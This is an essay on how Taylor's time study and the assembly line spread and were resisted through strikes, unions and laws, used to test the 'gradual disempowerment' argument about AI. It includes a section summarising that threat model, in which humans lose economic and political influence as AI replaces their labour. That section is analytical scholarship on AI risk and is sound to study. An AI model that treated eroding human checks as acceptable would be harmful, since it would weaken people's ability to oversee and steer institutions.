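# How time study and the assembly line spread and were checked, and what this suggests about gradual disempowerment by AI

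## What is compared, and the terms needed

Managerial control is how managers set the method, pace and staffing of a job and make sure that workers keep to them. Time study and the moving assembly line are two techniques for doing this. In time study, an observer times the parts of a job and uses the results to calculate a standard time for the whole. From the 1880s, Frederick Taylor, an American engineer, built a system around time study that included planning departments, standard methods and incentive pay. This system is called scientific management, or Taylorism. In 1913, the Ford Motor Company began moving its cars past its workers on an assembly line, and from then on the speed of the line set the pace of work.

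Both techniques took decisions away from the people doing the work. For most of the nineteenth century, skilled craftsmen in the machine trades had run much of the workshop because they knew how to make the product, which took years to learn. They lost decision authority, the recognised power to settle a question such as the pace of work, a dismissal or an investment. Workers fought this by striking, forming unions and pressing for laws, and in some countries they won works councils, which are elected bodies of employees with legal rights to information, consultation or consent. Any of these counts as a check if it blocked, slowed or reshaped a technique, or made it more expensive for employers to use.

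AI systems now make some of the decisions that managers took over from workers a century ago, and a few that managers always kept for themselves. Whether the same checks would work again depends on what each of them relied on. A strike, for example, works because the employer needs the strikers' labor, and an employer with a machine that does their job may not need it.

Schneider and Vipond (2023) argue in *The Past and Future of Work* that only history can show the long-run effects of a technology, but that the past case has to match the present one in scale and in kind, or good data will still produce a bad forecast. They compare AI to the First Industrial Revolution, roughly 1750 to 1850, when machines took over the manual work of spinners and weavers. Taylor's stopwatch did not take over anyone's manual work, so the history of time study is a poor guide to mass job loss. It is a better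 guide to what happens when people keep their jobs but lose their say over how to do them.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment*, which Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) posted in January, makes the case for expecting the old checks to fail. A conference version, *Position* (2025), followed in July. In the paper's account, people lose their influence over the economy, culture and states slowly and without any plot, because firms, governments and individuals each find it worthwhile to hand one more task to a machine. Most other accounts of an AI catastrophe describe a sudden takeover.

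Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that large institutions mostly deliver what people want, though nothing guarantees it. They call this "alignment", by which they don't mean that the institutions are just or that everyone is satisfied. They think people bring it about explicitly when they vote, choose what to buy, boycott or strike. It also comes about implicitly, because economies and governments can't run without human labour and thought. In their example, a customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas all work for pay, and she has the money because somebody pays for her work too. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. Kulveit and colleagues think alignment comes mostly from this dependence on human labour and thought, which people overlook because nobody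 has ever lived without it.

If AI replaces human labour and thought, both routes weaken. One objection is that machines have been replacing labour for two centuries and people are richer for it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines either made workers more productive or took over a narrow task, which left people free to move to harder ones. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone still has to know which sum to do. An AI system may come to do both, leaving no harder task to move to. The whole argument depends on this claim, which is more about what AI will become than about the historical record.

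The remaining steps concern why nobody stops it. Markets and states already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. A firm that insists on close human oversight risks losing to one that doesn't. Young people stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, and employers stop paying for the training, so human skill declines before the machines are ready. Problems in one institution also spread to others. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and influencing public opinion, and a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less need of its citizens. The milder end point is *relative* disempowerment, in which people may stay comfortable through shares, redistribution or a basic income, while their part in economic decisions shrinks towards nothing. The harsher one is *absolute* disempowerment,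 in which they struggle to meet basic needs.

The paper discusses unions and strikes only briefly. It lists going on strike among the ways people deliberately steer the economy, along with boycotts, ethical shopping, choosing an employer and giving to charity. It then adds, in part of a sentence, that workers and unions will lose leverage once employers have AI alternatives. It gives no examples or figures for this, and focuses more on the implicit route.

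But a strike doesn't belong entirely on the explicit side. It is a deliberate act, yet its force comes from the employer's need for the strikers, so it puts little pressure on an employer who can do without them. A vote still counts when the voter is of no economic use, so long as the law stands. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about the implicit route, strikes should be among the forms of influence that people lose early.

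*Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* (2026), a study of digital technology and union busting, describes a strike by graduate workers at Boston University during which an email suggested using generative AI in their place. After a backlash, the university denied any such intention, and the study found no evidence that it had used AI this way. The study adds that universities have their own reasons for keeping graduate workers enrolled, but most other employers who could replace strikers with AI would probably do so well before a walkout. If so, few people will see AI break a strike, even where it has destroyed workers' leverage, and counting broken strikes will understate its effect.

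The research Kulveit and colleagues would like to see includes historical analysis of similar dynamics in past technological transitions. The spread of time study and the assembly line is one such transition. It is a useful case because people publicly resisted it for decades, and critics such as Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complain that the gradual disempowerment argument leaves out organised resistance.

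### Three kinds of workers' power

Most of the terms for describing what a check relied on come from the sociologists Erik Olin Wright and Beverly Silver. In *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise*, Wright (2000) distinguished structural power from associational power. Structural power "results simply from the location of workers within the economic system". A welder has it in a town that is short of welders, and so does a signalman on a busy railway, even if neither belongs to an organisation. Associational power comes from organising, for example in a union or a party.

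Wright mentioned two sources of structural power, a tight labour market and a strategic position within a key industry. Silver (2003), in *Forces of Labor*, called them marketplace and workplace bargaining power. Marketplace bargaining power comes from being hard to replace, whether because of scarce skills, low unemployment or another source of income. Workplace bargaining power comes from being able to stop production well beyond one's own post. The assembly line reduced workers' marketplace power by breaking skilled work into simple motions that an employer could teach to people with little or no factory experience. It increased their workplace power by tying every post to the next, so that a few workers in the right place could halt a plant. Silver points out that observers early in the twentieth century were sure Ford's methods would end labour movements, and that opinion reversed only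 after unions had succeeded in mass production. That reversal is a reason for caution in forecasting AI's effect on labour, although the workers' new leverage existed because the line still needed people.

Institutional power was added later, mainly by researchers in Germany. Schmalz, Ludwig and Webster (2018), in *The Power Resources Approach*, describe it as power that rests on the rights, contracts and official procedures produced by earlier struggles and bargains. Its great advantage is that it lasts, so a legal right to consultation still holds in a year when the union is weak and jobs are scarce. But the rules that give a union its rights also limit what it may do, and institutional power can weaken even while the institutions remain. By their account, this has happened in Germany, where the institutions have stayed largely intact on paper since the 1980s while workers' other sources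 of power have shrunk and negotiations have become increasingly lopsided.

That literature has not settled how long institutional power can outlast the other two, and this is the open question that matters most for AI. No country has yet tried to keep labour rights while the need for labour disappears.

Works councils fit more than one category. Wright counts them as associational power. Schmalz and colleagues put the council itself under associational power and the law that establishes it under institutional power. This seems right, because a council has little leverage without legal rights. "Institutional" is therefore the better label when a council's leverage comes from those rights. Schmalz and colleagues also add a fourth kind, societal power, meaning allies outside the workforce and public sympathy, and *The power resources approach* (Schmalz 2025) keeps the same four. Public sympathy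 matters here mostly where it helped to win a law or a strike, so it needs no separate heading.

Wright also suggested why employers sometimes put up with all this. He proposed that organised workers at first only cost employers money, but that past some threshold their strength begins to benefit employers through better training, bargained cooperation and a workforce that accepts new machinery because it feels secure. These benefits all depend on the employer having workers to train and win over, so an employer without workers would lose this reason to compromise.

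### Three degrees of transfer

Much of the disagreement about historical parallels comes from using "handing decisions to AI" to mean very different things, so it helps to separate three degrees of handover.

In *direction*, AI tells people what to do, and they still do the work. For example, an app picks a courier's next order, route and expected delivery time, and the courier makes the delivery. Direction includes most of what people now call algorithmic management, which is software that assigns, times, monitors or judges work, or disciplines workers.

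In *partial transfer*, AI does part of the work and makes some of the managerial decisions. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, opened a shop in the city in April 2026 with an AI agent called Luna managing the human staff. In August, Luna moved to dismiss an employee who had come late to 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had forgotten a policy it wrote itself. According to Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, Luna gave repeated warnings and then recommended the dismissal, and people reviewed the decision and carried it out. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, saw no clear purpose in the shop beyond marketing for the startup. The shop may well be a stunt, but it clearly shows an arrangement in which people work on the shop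 floor, software manages them, and other people make the final decision on a firing.

In *near-full transfer*, AI does most of the work and makes most of the decisions. An example is an online shop where software chooses the stock, writes the listings, sets the prices, answers the customers and pays the suppliers, while the owner reads a monthly statement.

Real cases won't always fit. *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Andon Labs also gave an agent named Mona a lease, a budget and full operational authority over a café in Stockholm. Mona therefore made nearly all of the decisions but, as software, presumably did very little of the physical work. Decisions and labour can pass to AI at different speeds, and the checks usually depend on labour, so Mona's baristas could still act as a check by walking out.

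Of the three cases, Taylorism resembles only direction. Taylor's planners told the machinist what to do and how long to take, but they still needed him to do the work. What happened to strikes and laws under Taylorism is therefore fairly direct evidence about couriers and warehouse workers today. It is weaker evidence about partial transfer. It applies to near-full transfer only if someone shows, for each check such as strikes or laws, that the condition the check relied on would still hold.

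Partial transfer may nevertheless last long enough to deserve as much attention as the extreme case. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that workers will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI acting alone. It also warns that if such teams win on efficiency while their output drifts away from what people value, people can lose influence even while they are still working.

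### What a check can achieve

A check such as a strike or a law can block a technique, slow it, reshape its use, or win workers payment for it, so asking only whether the unions stopped it is too blunt. For example, an office might plan to install software that counts every employee's keystrokes. If the staff object and management drops the plan, the check has blocked the technique. If the staff representatives insist on a consultation and the software arrives a year late, they have slowed it. If it arrives on time, but with an agreement that no one will lose a job over the numbers, they have reshaped its use. If management installs it exactly as planned and raises everybody's pay to keep the peace, the staff have won payment for it.

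A single check can do several of these at once, and recent examples involving AI tend to be reshapings. The Writers Guild of America, the American screenwriters' union, made generative AI a central issue in its 2023 strike. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) recounts that the resulting agreement protects writers' authorship and their work while leaving them free to use the software. The agreement does not settle whether studios may train models on writers' scripts. A Spanish law of 2021 leaves in place algorithms that affect working conditions, hiring or keeping a job, but requires that employee representatives receive information about the algorithms' rules and parameters.

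These results affect decision authority differently. Blocking a technique leaves authority where it was. Reshaping it returns some authority to workers, sometimes only a little. Payment returns none, because the worker has more money but the manager still sets the pace. That can be a perfectly good outcome for a union whose members want higher wages. It is much less good in light of Kulveit and colleagues' concern, because people who are well paid but decide nothing are close to what they mean by relative disempowerment.

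## Taylor's time study and the first firms to adopt it, 1880 to 1915

### What craftsmen controlled

Frederick Taylor came from a wealthy Philadelphia family, turned down university for an apprenticeship, and in 1878 took a labourer's job in the machine shop of the Midvale Steel Company. He soon became gang boss over the lathes and found that the workmen really ran the shop. In *Principles of Scientific Management*, Taylor (1911) recalled that they had agreed among themselves how fast to do every job, which limited output to about a third of what he considered a good day's work. They told each newcomer the agreed pace and drove out anyone who ignored it.

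The knowledge that gave them this power was spread among many men. Taylor estimated that a works with 500 to 1,000 men might contain twenty or thirty trades, each passed down by word of mouth. Within one trade there might be fifty or a hundred ways of doing the same small operation. Foremen had usually been good craftsmen, but none knew all the trades and methods, and Taylor reckoned that his men together had ten times his own knowledge and skill. A manager who suspected that a job could be done faster had only the quickest recorded time and his own guess to go by.

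Craftsmen shared control of the shop with foremen. Nelson's *Industrial Engineering and the Industrial Enterprise, 1890-1940* (1995) describes foremen who hired and fired, organised materials, directed the machines and recorded the costs, largely without interference from above. The workmen had a large say in how they worked and how fast.

Workers limited their output because of the way employers set piece rates. Taylor observed that most employers had a fixed idea of what a given class of workman ought to earn in a day. Suppose a machinist makes five pieces a day at 50 cents each, earning $2.50. He finds he can make eight, and takes home $4. His employer thinks $2.50 is the proper wage for a machinist and cuts the price to 31 cents, so he and everyone else on that job must now make eight pieces to earn what they used to earn from five. Workers held back their output to protect themselves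 from such cuts. Taylor called this "soldiering" and thought it the greatest evil in industry, but when friends in the shop asked him whether they should turn out more work, he admitted that in their place he would refuse too.

As gang boss, Taylor fought the machinists anyway, for about three years. He sacked men or lowered their wages, cut piece prices, and trained inexperienced workers who promised to work faster, though most of them gave in to the others. The machinists broke their machines and blamed him for driving the machines too hard, until he made the men pay towards the repairs. By the end, output had risen a good deal and in many cases doubled. Taylor put his success down partly to his background. He said the owners believed him over the machinists because he wasn't a workman's son. Unlike an ordinary foreman, he also lived away from the workmen's neighbourhood, where people would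 have abused his wife and stoned his children.

The fight began after a long depression, when many mechanics couldn't find work in their trades. The machinists should have been easy to replace, but they held out for years. If Taylor's account is right, restriction of output depended less on scarce labour than on the men's loyalty to one another and the management's ignorance of how long a job should take. Taylor tried to give management that knowledge through time study.

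### How Taylor's system worked

Taylor first used a stopwatch for time study in 1883, as foreman at Midvale. *Shop Management* (Taylor, 1911), first published as a paper in 1903, contains the fullest description of the method.

The observer first split a job into elements. For a labourer loading pig iron (crude iron cast in heavy bars) into a railway car, these were picking up the pig, walking with it on the level, walking up the plank, dropping it and walking back empty. He timed each element separately, in hundredths of a minute or per foot walked, usually on more than one man, and averaged the results. This was slower than timing the whole job, but the employer could reuse the element times for other jobs. For example, an observer who had timed a man wheeling a barrow of sand needed to time only the filling to get a figure for clay. Sanford Thompson, an engineer who worked with Taylor,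 spent six years from 1896 timing eight building trades that neither man knew well, and the material on one trade filled about 250 pages. Taylor and Thompson meant to sell tables of these times to employers, who could then set a time for laying bricks without consulting a bricklayer.

Thompson also designed a case that looked like a pocket notebook and hid up to three stopwatches, which the observer worked by pressing on the cover. Taylor said he didn't believe in spying on workmen, but he recommended the hidden watches for cases where telling the man he was being timed "would only result in a row".

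The sum of the elements covered only uninterrupted work, so time had to be added for interruptions. The observer worked out how much by comparing the sum with the time the whole job had taken. In Taylor's barrow example, rest and other necessary delays took up about 27% of the time. Taylor conceded that these were the hardest items to time and to decide on.

A standard time also needed a standard method, since a man with a slack lathe belt or a poor cutting tool could not keep up with one who had good equipment. Taylor gave the example of two cutting steels, one that could run at sixty feet a minute and one that could run at only twelve, and most shops used a mixture without knowing which was which. He wanted uniform tools, even if they were all second-rate, because men given a mixture would set their pace by the worst. Under his system the workman no longer chose the shape of his tool or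 the tightness of his belt.

Clerks wrote the result on an instruction card. A machinist's card listed the drawing, the special tools, where to start each cut, the depth and number of cuts, the machine's speed, the time allowed and the rate of pay. The clerks belonged to a planning department, for which Taylor listed seventeen functions, including time study, cost accounts, hiring and discipline. He wrote that "all possible brain work should be removed from the shop" and moved to this department. At the Bethlehem Steel Company in Pennsylvania, where he consulted from 1898 to 1901, planners in one room directed a machine shop more than a quarter of a mile long. He thought the department could, in theory, run a factory for a month while the manager was away.

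The last change on the shop floor replaced the foreman with eight "functional" foremen. Four worked in the planning room and handled the order of work, the instruction cards, times and costs, and discipline. The other four worked among the men: one prepared each job, one oversaw machine speeds, one inspected the work and one looked after repairs. Taylor thought no firm could find enough foremen able to do all of this, but that it could train a man in six to eighteen months to do one of the eight jobs.

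He expected the same saving at the machines, where employers could use "comparatively cheap men" on complicated work because the planning was done elsewhere and four bosses were on hand to help. At Bethlehem, he reported, former labourers made up about 95% of the men doing rough machining on his bonus system and about 25% of those doing the finishing.

### What the stopwatch could not measure

Later engineers added a formal step called pace rating, in which the observer judges how fast the worker is working compared with a normal worker. Suppose an element takes 0.80 minutes on average, and the observer rates the worker's pace at 110% of normal. A normal worker would then need 0.80 × 1.10 = 0.88 minutes. Adding a 15% allowance for rest and delays gives a standard time of 0.88 × 1.15 = 1.012 minutes, or about 474 pieces in an eight-hour day.

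Only the 0.80 minutes came from the stopwatch. If the observer had judged the worker's pace normal, the standard time would have been 0.80 × 1.15 = 0.92 minutes, or about 522 pieces a day, nearly fifty more for the same pay. If he had kept the 110% rating but allowed only 10% for rest, the standard time would have been 0.968 minutes, or about 496 pieces. This gives workers who know it a good reason to look busy while going slowly, and observers who suspect them a good reason to lower the rating. There may be no honest way to settle the difference to within a few per cent, even though an error of that size matters a lot to someone who does the job all day.

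Taylor timed what he called a first-class man working fast instead of rating a worker's pace in this way, so he used his judgement in choosing the man. In the Bethlehem yards he deliberately made the tasks so severe that no more than one labourer in five could keep up. One could argue for a standard that one man in five can meet, or three in five, or nearly everybody. The choice depends on what the employer wants and what the workers will put up with, so more careful timing won't settle it.

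### Paying for the task

Taylor objected that existing bonus schemes rewarded men for having been slow. Under the most popular one, the Towne-Halsey plan, the employer took the quickest time on record as the standard and paid a man who beat it a share of the savings, often a third. Taylor imagined two men on 20 cents an hour, each with a job that could be done in one hour. At first "Smart" drags his out to four hours, and "Honest" takes an hour and a half. When both later do the job in an hour, Smart collects 40 cents and Honest about 23. An employer who knew from time study that the job could be done in an hour could avoid this.

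Taylor's own scheme, the differential piece rate, paid a high rate per piece to a man who completed the day's task and a low rate to one who fell short. He first used it at Midvale in 1884, for turning a steel forging. Machinists had been turning four or five a day at 50 cents each. After a time study, Taylor set the task at ten a day and paid 35 cents per forging to a man who made ten and 25 cents per forging to a man who made fewer.

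| Forgings in a day | Price for each | Day's pay |
|---|---|---|
| 5, under the old rate | 50 cents | $2.50 |
| 5, under the new rate | 25 cents | $1.25 |
| 9, under the new rate | 25 cents | $2.25 |
| 10, under the new rate | 35 cents | $3.50 |

A machinist who kept making five forgings a day lost half his wages. One who made nine still earned less than before, and making a tenth raised his pay for the day by $1.25. The lathe cost the company $3.37 a day to run regardless of output. Five forgings had cost $2.50 in wages plus $3.37 for the lathe, a total of $5.87, or $1.17 each. Ten now cost $3.50 in wages plus the same $3.37, a total of $6.87, or 69 cents each. Output doubled, pay rose by 40%, and the cost of a forging fell by about 41%.

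Taylor wrote that in over ten years, men who understood the work hardly ever failed to finish ten forgings a day. He also wrote that during the slump of 1893 someone mistakenly replaced the differential rate on this job with a flat 25 cents per forging, and output fell to between six and eight a day. He took this as the best possible proof that the differential worked. But the mistake also cut the price for a man making ten from 35 cents per forging to 25, so the machinists may have decided that $2.50 wasn't worth the effort of making ten.

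Henry Gantt, who worked with Taylor at Bethlehem, designed a gentler version. A man who completed the task earned a bonus, and one who missed it still got his ordinary day's pay. Taylor thought this suited more kinds of work, especially where jobs changed daily or the men were new to the system.

The pay rises didn't go to everyone. At a factory in Fitchburg, Massachusetts, about 120 young women inspected steel balls for bicycle bearings. Thompson timed them, seated them too far apart to talk, gave them two short breaks, and cut the working day from ten and a half hours to eight and a half. He also brought in piece work, with a higher rate for accuracy. Weekly pay rose from $3.50–$4.50 to $6.50–$9.00, and fewer defective balls got through. But 35 women now did the work of the 120, and on those figures the inspectors' total weekly wages fell from at least $420 to at most $315.

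### The story of Schmidt

Taylor's most famous example came from the Bethlehem yard. As he told it in *Principles*, a gang of about 75 men was loading 80,000 tons of pig iron into railway cars at 12½ tons per man per day. He and his assistants calculated that a first-class man should load 47 or 48 tons. They watched the gang for three or four days, picked out four promising men, and settled on one they called Schmidt, a small Pennsylvania Dutchman who trotted home after work and was building a house. In a long conversation that Taylor wrote out in comic dialect, Schmidt was asked whether he was a "high-priced man" and told to obey without talking back. The next day a man with a watch told him when to lift, walk and rest. By half past five he had loaded 47½ tons, and he rarely failed to do so over the next three years. His pay rose from $1.15 to $1.85 a day.

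Schmidt was moving nearly four times as much iron for 60% more money, and the company's wage cost per ton fell from about 9 cents to about 4. Taylor justified this by saying that the method rested on a science of fatigue that Schmidt was too stupid to understand. Taylor's mathematician, Carl Barth, had calculated that a man handling 92-pound pigs of iron could be under load for only 43% of the day, and Taylor argued that Schmidt, left to himself, would have been exhausted before noon.

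The pig-iron story in *Principles* is more elaborate than the earlier version in *Shop Management*, which has no Schmidt, no conversation and nobody ordering him to sit down. The earlier version describes a man of about 130 pounds who went onto ordinary piece work. It also describes opposition that *Principles* leaves out. The men who followed him onto the job gave it up one after another because others had persuaded or frightened them. Some got better-paid work from people who wanted to stop the experiment, and the resistance lasted about two months. According to the *Letter to the Editor* on how *Principles* came about, Morris Cooke, an associate who helped to write the book, took the pig-iron story from Taylor's talks and embellished it to make it livelier.

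In 1974 the management historians Charles Wrege and Amedeo Perroni compared the story with a June 1899 report by James Gillespie and Hartley Wolle, who had run the trial for Taylor. They concluded that Taylor had largely invented the story. According to Literary Hub's *How Middle Management Made the Modern World*, the trial began on 13 March 1899, when Gillespie and Wolle took ten men they thought especially fast, had them load iron as quickly as they could, and multiplied the rate across a whole day. Taylor always insisted that his standards didn't come from short spurts, but this one started from one. He knew in 1911 that many readers doubted the figure of 47½ tons, and he defended it in a footnote with more data.

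Taylor's figures for the whole yard at Bethlehem still show that men on piece work handled about three and a half times as much as men on day wages and earned more, at $1.88 a day. But the invention undermines the claim that an impartial science had set the task, and that claim was Taylor's reason for saying that workers had nothing to bargain about.

### The Eastern Rate Case

Before 1910 few people outside engineering had heard of Taylor. That year railroads in the eastern United States asked their federal regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission, for higher freight rates. Louis Brandeis, a lawyer who later joined the Supreme Court, argued that the railroads didn't need the increase because better management could save them a million dollars a day, and he called several of Taylor's followers as witnesses. About half of the brief he submitted in January 1911 dealt with scientific management.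 FEE, a free-market advocacy group, calls his argument about management the winning one.

Brandeis also persuaded Taylor's circle, who had used several labels for their work, to agree on "scientific management", a term they had until then used informally. The phrase became popular within weeks. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Frederick Taylor's Apprenticeship*, the case made Taylor a household name. *Principles* came out the next year to an eager public.

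The million dollars was a projection, and the commission was hearing about a system that very few railroad workers had ever seen. The best-known railroad example was the work of Harrington Emerson, a consultant and sometime follower of Taylor, in the locomotive shops of the Santa Fe. *On the Track of Efficiency* (2011) reports that Emerson introduced a way of scheduling repairs there in 1904, and that by 1925 most major railroads were scheduling repairs too, partly because of the regulatory pressure that Brandeis had helped to create. So the case did eventually change how railroads worked, but through better scheduling of engine repairs rather than through timing labourers and telling them when to rest.

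### What happened in 181 factories

Nelson (1992), in *A Mental Revolution*, gives the best picture of what the early adopters did. Between 1901 and 1915, Taylor's associates introduced scientific management in 181 American factories and a smaller number of other businesses. The basic list comes from a 1917 book by C. Bertrand Thompson, one of those associates. Some of the factories were large and modern, such as the Pullman railway car works and the Remington typewriter plant, and others were small and primitive. About a third made goods in volume for mass markets. Most of the factories either had to move a lot of material between many workstations or already had managers keen on reform.

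In a third of the factories, nobody carried out time studies, because the earlier changes had caused too much controversy. In others, such as the Franklin car company and several textile mills, the consultants did little except improve schedules and the routing of materials. Nelson concludes that at least half of the employees were onlookers, who might have had different tools or fewer delays but did their jobs as before. Elsewhere he writes that they "must have been" onlookers, so this is an estimate based on what the consultants worked on rather than a count. Very few firms adopted the eight functional foremen. Production improved mostly because of fewer delays and more wage incentives, and hardly at all because of better ways to do a given task.

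Foremen were the clearest losers. They lost much of their authority to higher managers and their staffs, and they resisted. Nelson finds that production workers' earnings usually rose, that they spent more of the day producing and less waiting, and that they had less discretion, especially where managers used time studies to set schedules or piece rates. Workers had even less discretion in the small minority of plants with individual instruction cards. Nelson (1974), in *Scientific Management, Systematic Management, and Labor, 1880–1915*, had already argued that practice bore only a "superficial resemblance" to what Taylor described.

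Taylor's full system stayed rare for several reasons. He thought a proper reorganisation took three or four years, but few consultants dared to ask a client for that long, because they needed quick results to justify their fees. Existing machinery and buildings also limited what they could rearrange. Resistance by foremen and workers was only one of the causes. But some factories went without time study because of the controversy, and there resistance blocked or at least delayed it before any law or national union campaign had much effect.

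The figures also leave out employers outside Taylor's circle who used a stopwatch but adopted nothing else from his system. In early 1913, managers at the Firestone tyre company asked Robert Holmes, an employee with no experience of time study, to find out why their tyre builders earned so much. He timed the men for one day and reported that the piece rates were too high, and the managers cut them. A strike followed, as one had at the US Army's Watertown Arsenal in 1911. Rate-cutting was the practice that had originally made workers restrict output, and managers could now use a measurement to justify it. Taylor had promised to end it, but the publicity from the rate case and *Principles* probably helped it to spread, since a careless employer could start timing workers in an afternoon.

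### Did Taylorism take away workers' skill?

In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), the political economist Harry Braverman argued that Taylor's real achievement was to separate thinking about work from doing it. Managers collected the craftsmen's knowledge, kept it in the planning department, and issued it as instructions that lower-paid workers could follow. Braverman believed that this had degraded work throughout the twentieth century and that later, kinder-sounding schools of management had only helped keep workers quiet. The book started a long debate among historians and sociologists over how far management had stripped workers of their skills.

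Taylor supplied plenty of evidence for this reading. He listed "gathering together all of the traditional knowledge" of the workmen as the managers' first new duty, and he boasted that former labourers were running Bethlehem's machines. His follower Frank Gilbreth mocked the complaint, comparing it to calling a surgeon a deskilled general practitioner. The comparison is weak, because a surgeon spends years learning a specialism that few others can practise, while Taylor's point was that an employer could train a labourer to do one repeated job.

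Nelson argues, more convincingly, that Braverman and those who followed him relied on Taylor's book rather than the plants' records. Those records show that scientific management didn't change the level of skill production required, and that very few firms even tried to replace skilled workers' expertise with a system. Nelson adds that the argument over skill has distracted from more serious charges that employers used time study to speed up work, cut rates and get rid of workers who were merely average.

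Nelson has the stronger case for the period before 1915. Taylor made up much of his best-known example, so his book is poor evidence of what happened in other people's factories. But Braverman wrote about a much longer period, and evidence from 181 factories where consultants mostly rearranged the schedules can't show what happened once managers had assembly lines and large engineering staffs of their own. Taylor may have described a kind of control that few employers of his day could afford or enforce.

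The two also disagree less about authority than about skill. Nelson accepts that workers lost discretion, and that the most highly skilled lost some of the managing they had done in practice. A machinist could keep all his skills while someone in the planning room decided the order of his jobs and how long each should take.

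## Strikes against the stopwatch and the ban in US government workshops, 1911 to 1949

In August 1911, about two dozen moulders walked out of a US Army gun factory because a man had come into their foundry with a stopwatch. They returned within a week. Their complaint reached Congress, which banned stopwatch studies in army and navy workshops from 1915 to 1949. Much larger strikes against time study in private factories failed.

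### The strike at Watertown Arsenal

The Watertown Arsenal, near Boston, employed about 400 men, mainly on carriages for coastal guns. They had an eight-hour day, seven full holidays and thirteen half-days a year, thirteen days of paid absence and generous pay if they were unable to work, according to *Den första strejken och dess följdverkningar* (Westlander, 2020), a Swedish essay that draws on Robert Kanigel's biography of Taylor. General William Crozier, who ran the army's weapons production and admired Taylor's methods, thought the men valued these jobs too much to strike. Taylor usually avoided firms with a unionised workforce. He had just boasted in *Principles* that thirty years of scientific management had not caused a single strike.

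Carl Barth, the mathematician behind Taylor's law of fatigue, started work at Watertown in 1909. Workers were losing a lot of time collecting tools and materials before each job, and for two years the changes mostly addressed that kind of waste. Barth and the officers trained managers, rearranged the shops, bought modern tools and analysed the work. Then Taylor sent Dwight Merrick, a specialist he had trained, to time the men. Merrick began in the machine shop, where nobody protested. In August he moved on to the foundry, which the reorganisation had hardly touched.

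There he timed a moulder named Hendry, who had 20 years' experience and said he couldn't do his job properly with a man standing over him. Merrick decided Hendry should make one mould every 24 minutes, which would earn him a bonus of a third of his day's pay. If he took 40 minutes or more, he would get only his ordinary wage. These figures fit a scheme that paid a man for half the time he saved. Finishing in 24 minutes saved 16 minutes and earned 8 minutes' extra pay, which is a third of 24.

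Hendry said that 40 minutes was too little, and a manager agreed to raise the limit to 50, which was how long Hendry had taken before Merrick came. But another moulder had also secretly timed Hendry, at 44 minutes. This gave the moulders their own measurement, which differed from that of Merrick, who had never worked as a moulder. At 44 minutes, Hendry would have earned no bonus under the first limit and about 7% under the second.

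Twenty-four of them wrote to the arsenal's commander. They called the stopwatch "humiliating to us" and "un-American in principle", and asked him to stop its use at once. The next day, 11 August, Merrick quarrelled with Joseph Cooney, an experienced moulder who refused to be timed. The arsenal dismissed Cooney, and the other moulders walked out with him. When their strike committee came to the gates, guards escorted it to the commander's office while soldiers stood outside. The management wouldn't let the strikers go to their lockers and had their clothes boxed and thrown into the yard. One moulder later complained that they had been treated like ex-convicts.

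The men went back to work after about a week, and officials took statements from them in the arsenal's recreation room. The moulders objected to how Merrick had calculated the allowance for rest, to his counting a helper's work in the standard time, and to his ignoring dangerous steps that a careful man takes slowly. The complaints went beyond his calculations. One man said that every time he turned round he found somebody with a watch watching him, and that it would make him too nervous to know what he was doing.

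The timing continued despite the strike. Union leaders told the moulders to stay at work, record what happened and prepare their case for congressmen due in Boston the following month. The War Department concluded that Taylor's system was saving it money. Men who beat their times earned more than their day wage but still hated the system, though Taylor thought higher pay answered every objection a worker could raise. Aitken, in *Scientific Management in Action*, the standard study of the strike, faults the system's promoters for being naive about the emotional side of work. That seems right about Hendry and Cooney, but the moulders also had a financial reason to distrust the time limit, since they would earn no bonus at their usual speed.

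### The House committee and Taylor's testimony

Barth told Taylor that Taylor could no longer say he had never caused a strike. Taylor was upset and blamed poor preparation. The strikers hadn't reported the walkout to their union in Boston, but a Boston newspaper put it in a headline on the second day, and the editor of the moulders' union journal came to see for himself. The Boston union then alerted its congressmen and the American Federation of Labor (AFL), the main national federation of unions.

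The AFL needed little persuading. Nelson explains that it firmly opposed scientific management by 1910, as did the machinists' union, and that many machine shop owners had brought in time study and incentive pay partly to draw their men away from the machinists' union. In April 1911, four months before the strike, the machinists' leaders had urged members to write to Congress about plans to use Taylor's system in the arsenals, and the moulders then gave them an actual grievance to present.

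The House of Representatives appointed a special committee of three. Its chairman, William B. Wilson, had gone into the coal mines as a boy and become a union official before he won his seat. The committee spent three days at Watertown in October 1911, where its questions exposed how little some foremen knew about the system they were supposed to run. It later heard more than forty witnesses, including machinists, blacksmiths, electricians and draughtsmen, and filled nearly 2,000 pages with testimony.

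Taylor appeared on 25 January 1912 and read from a prepared statement for about seven hours. He began with a long list of things that scientific management was not, including time study, a bonus scheme and "holding a stopwatch on a man and writing things down about him". These were only tools, he said, and scientific management itself was a "complete mental revolution" in which both sides stopped arguing over how to divide the surplus and worked together to enlarge it. Nelson reads this partly as a defence against the trouble that piecemeal adoption had caused. The definition was also convenient for Taylor, because it implied that any factory where the stopwatch had led to a strike had not been practising scientific management.

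Wilson, the chairman, kept asking about power, including what a worker could do if management set an unfair task. Taylor answered that the worker could refuse to work at that pace, and reminded Wilson that under scientific management workmen and managers were "the best of friends". If an injustice did occur, he said, the worker had only to protest and management would look into it carefully. Wilson replied that managers still held the power and would decide how far the worker could intervene. When someone asked Taylor how he calculated the allowance for interruptions and delays, he said "through a very careful study". Westlander reports Kanigel's view that such vagueness was a trick to protect the system from attack. It may have been, but Taylor also had no precise answer to give, because the allowance was a judgement.

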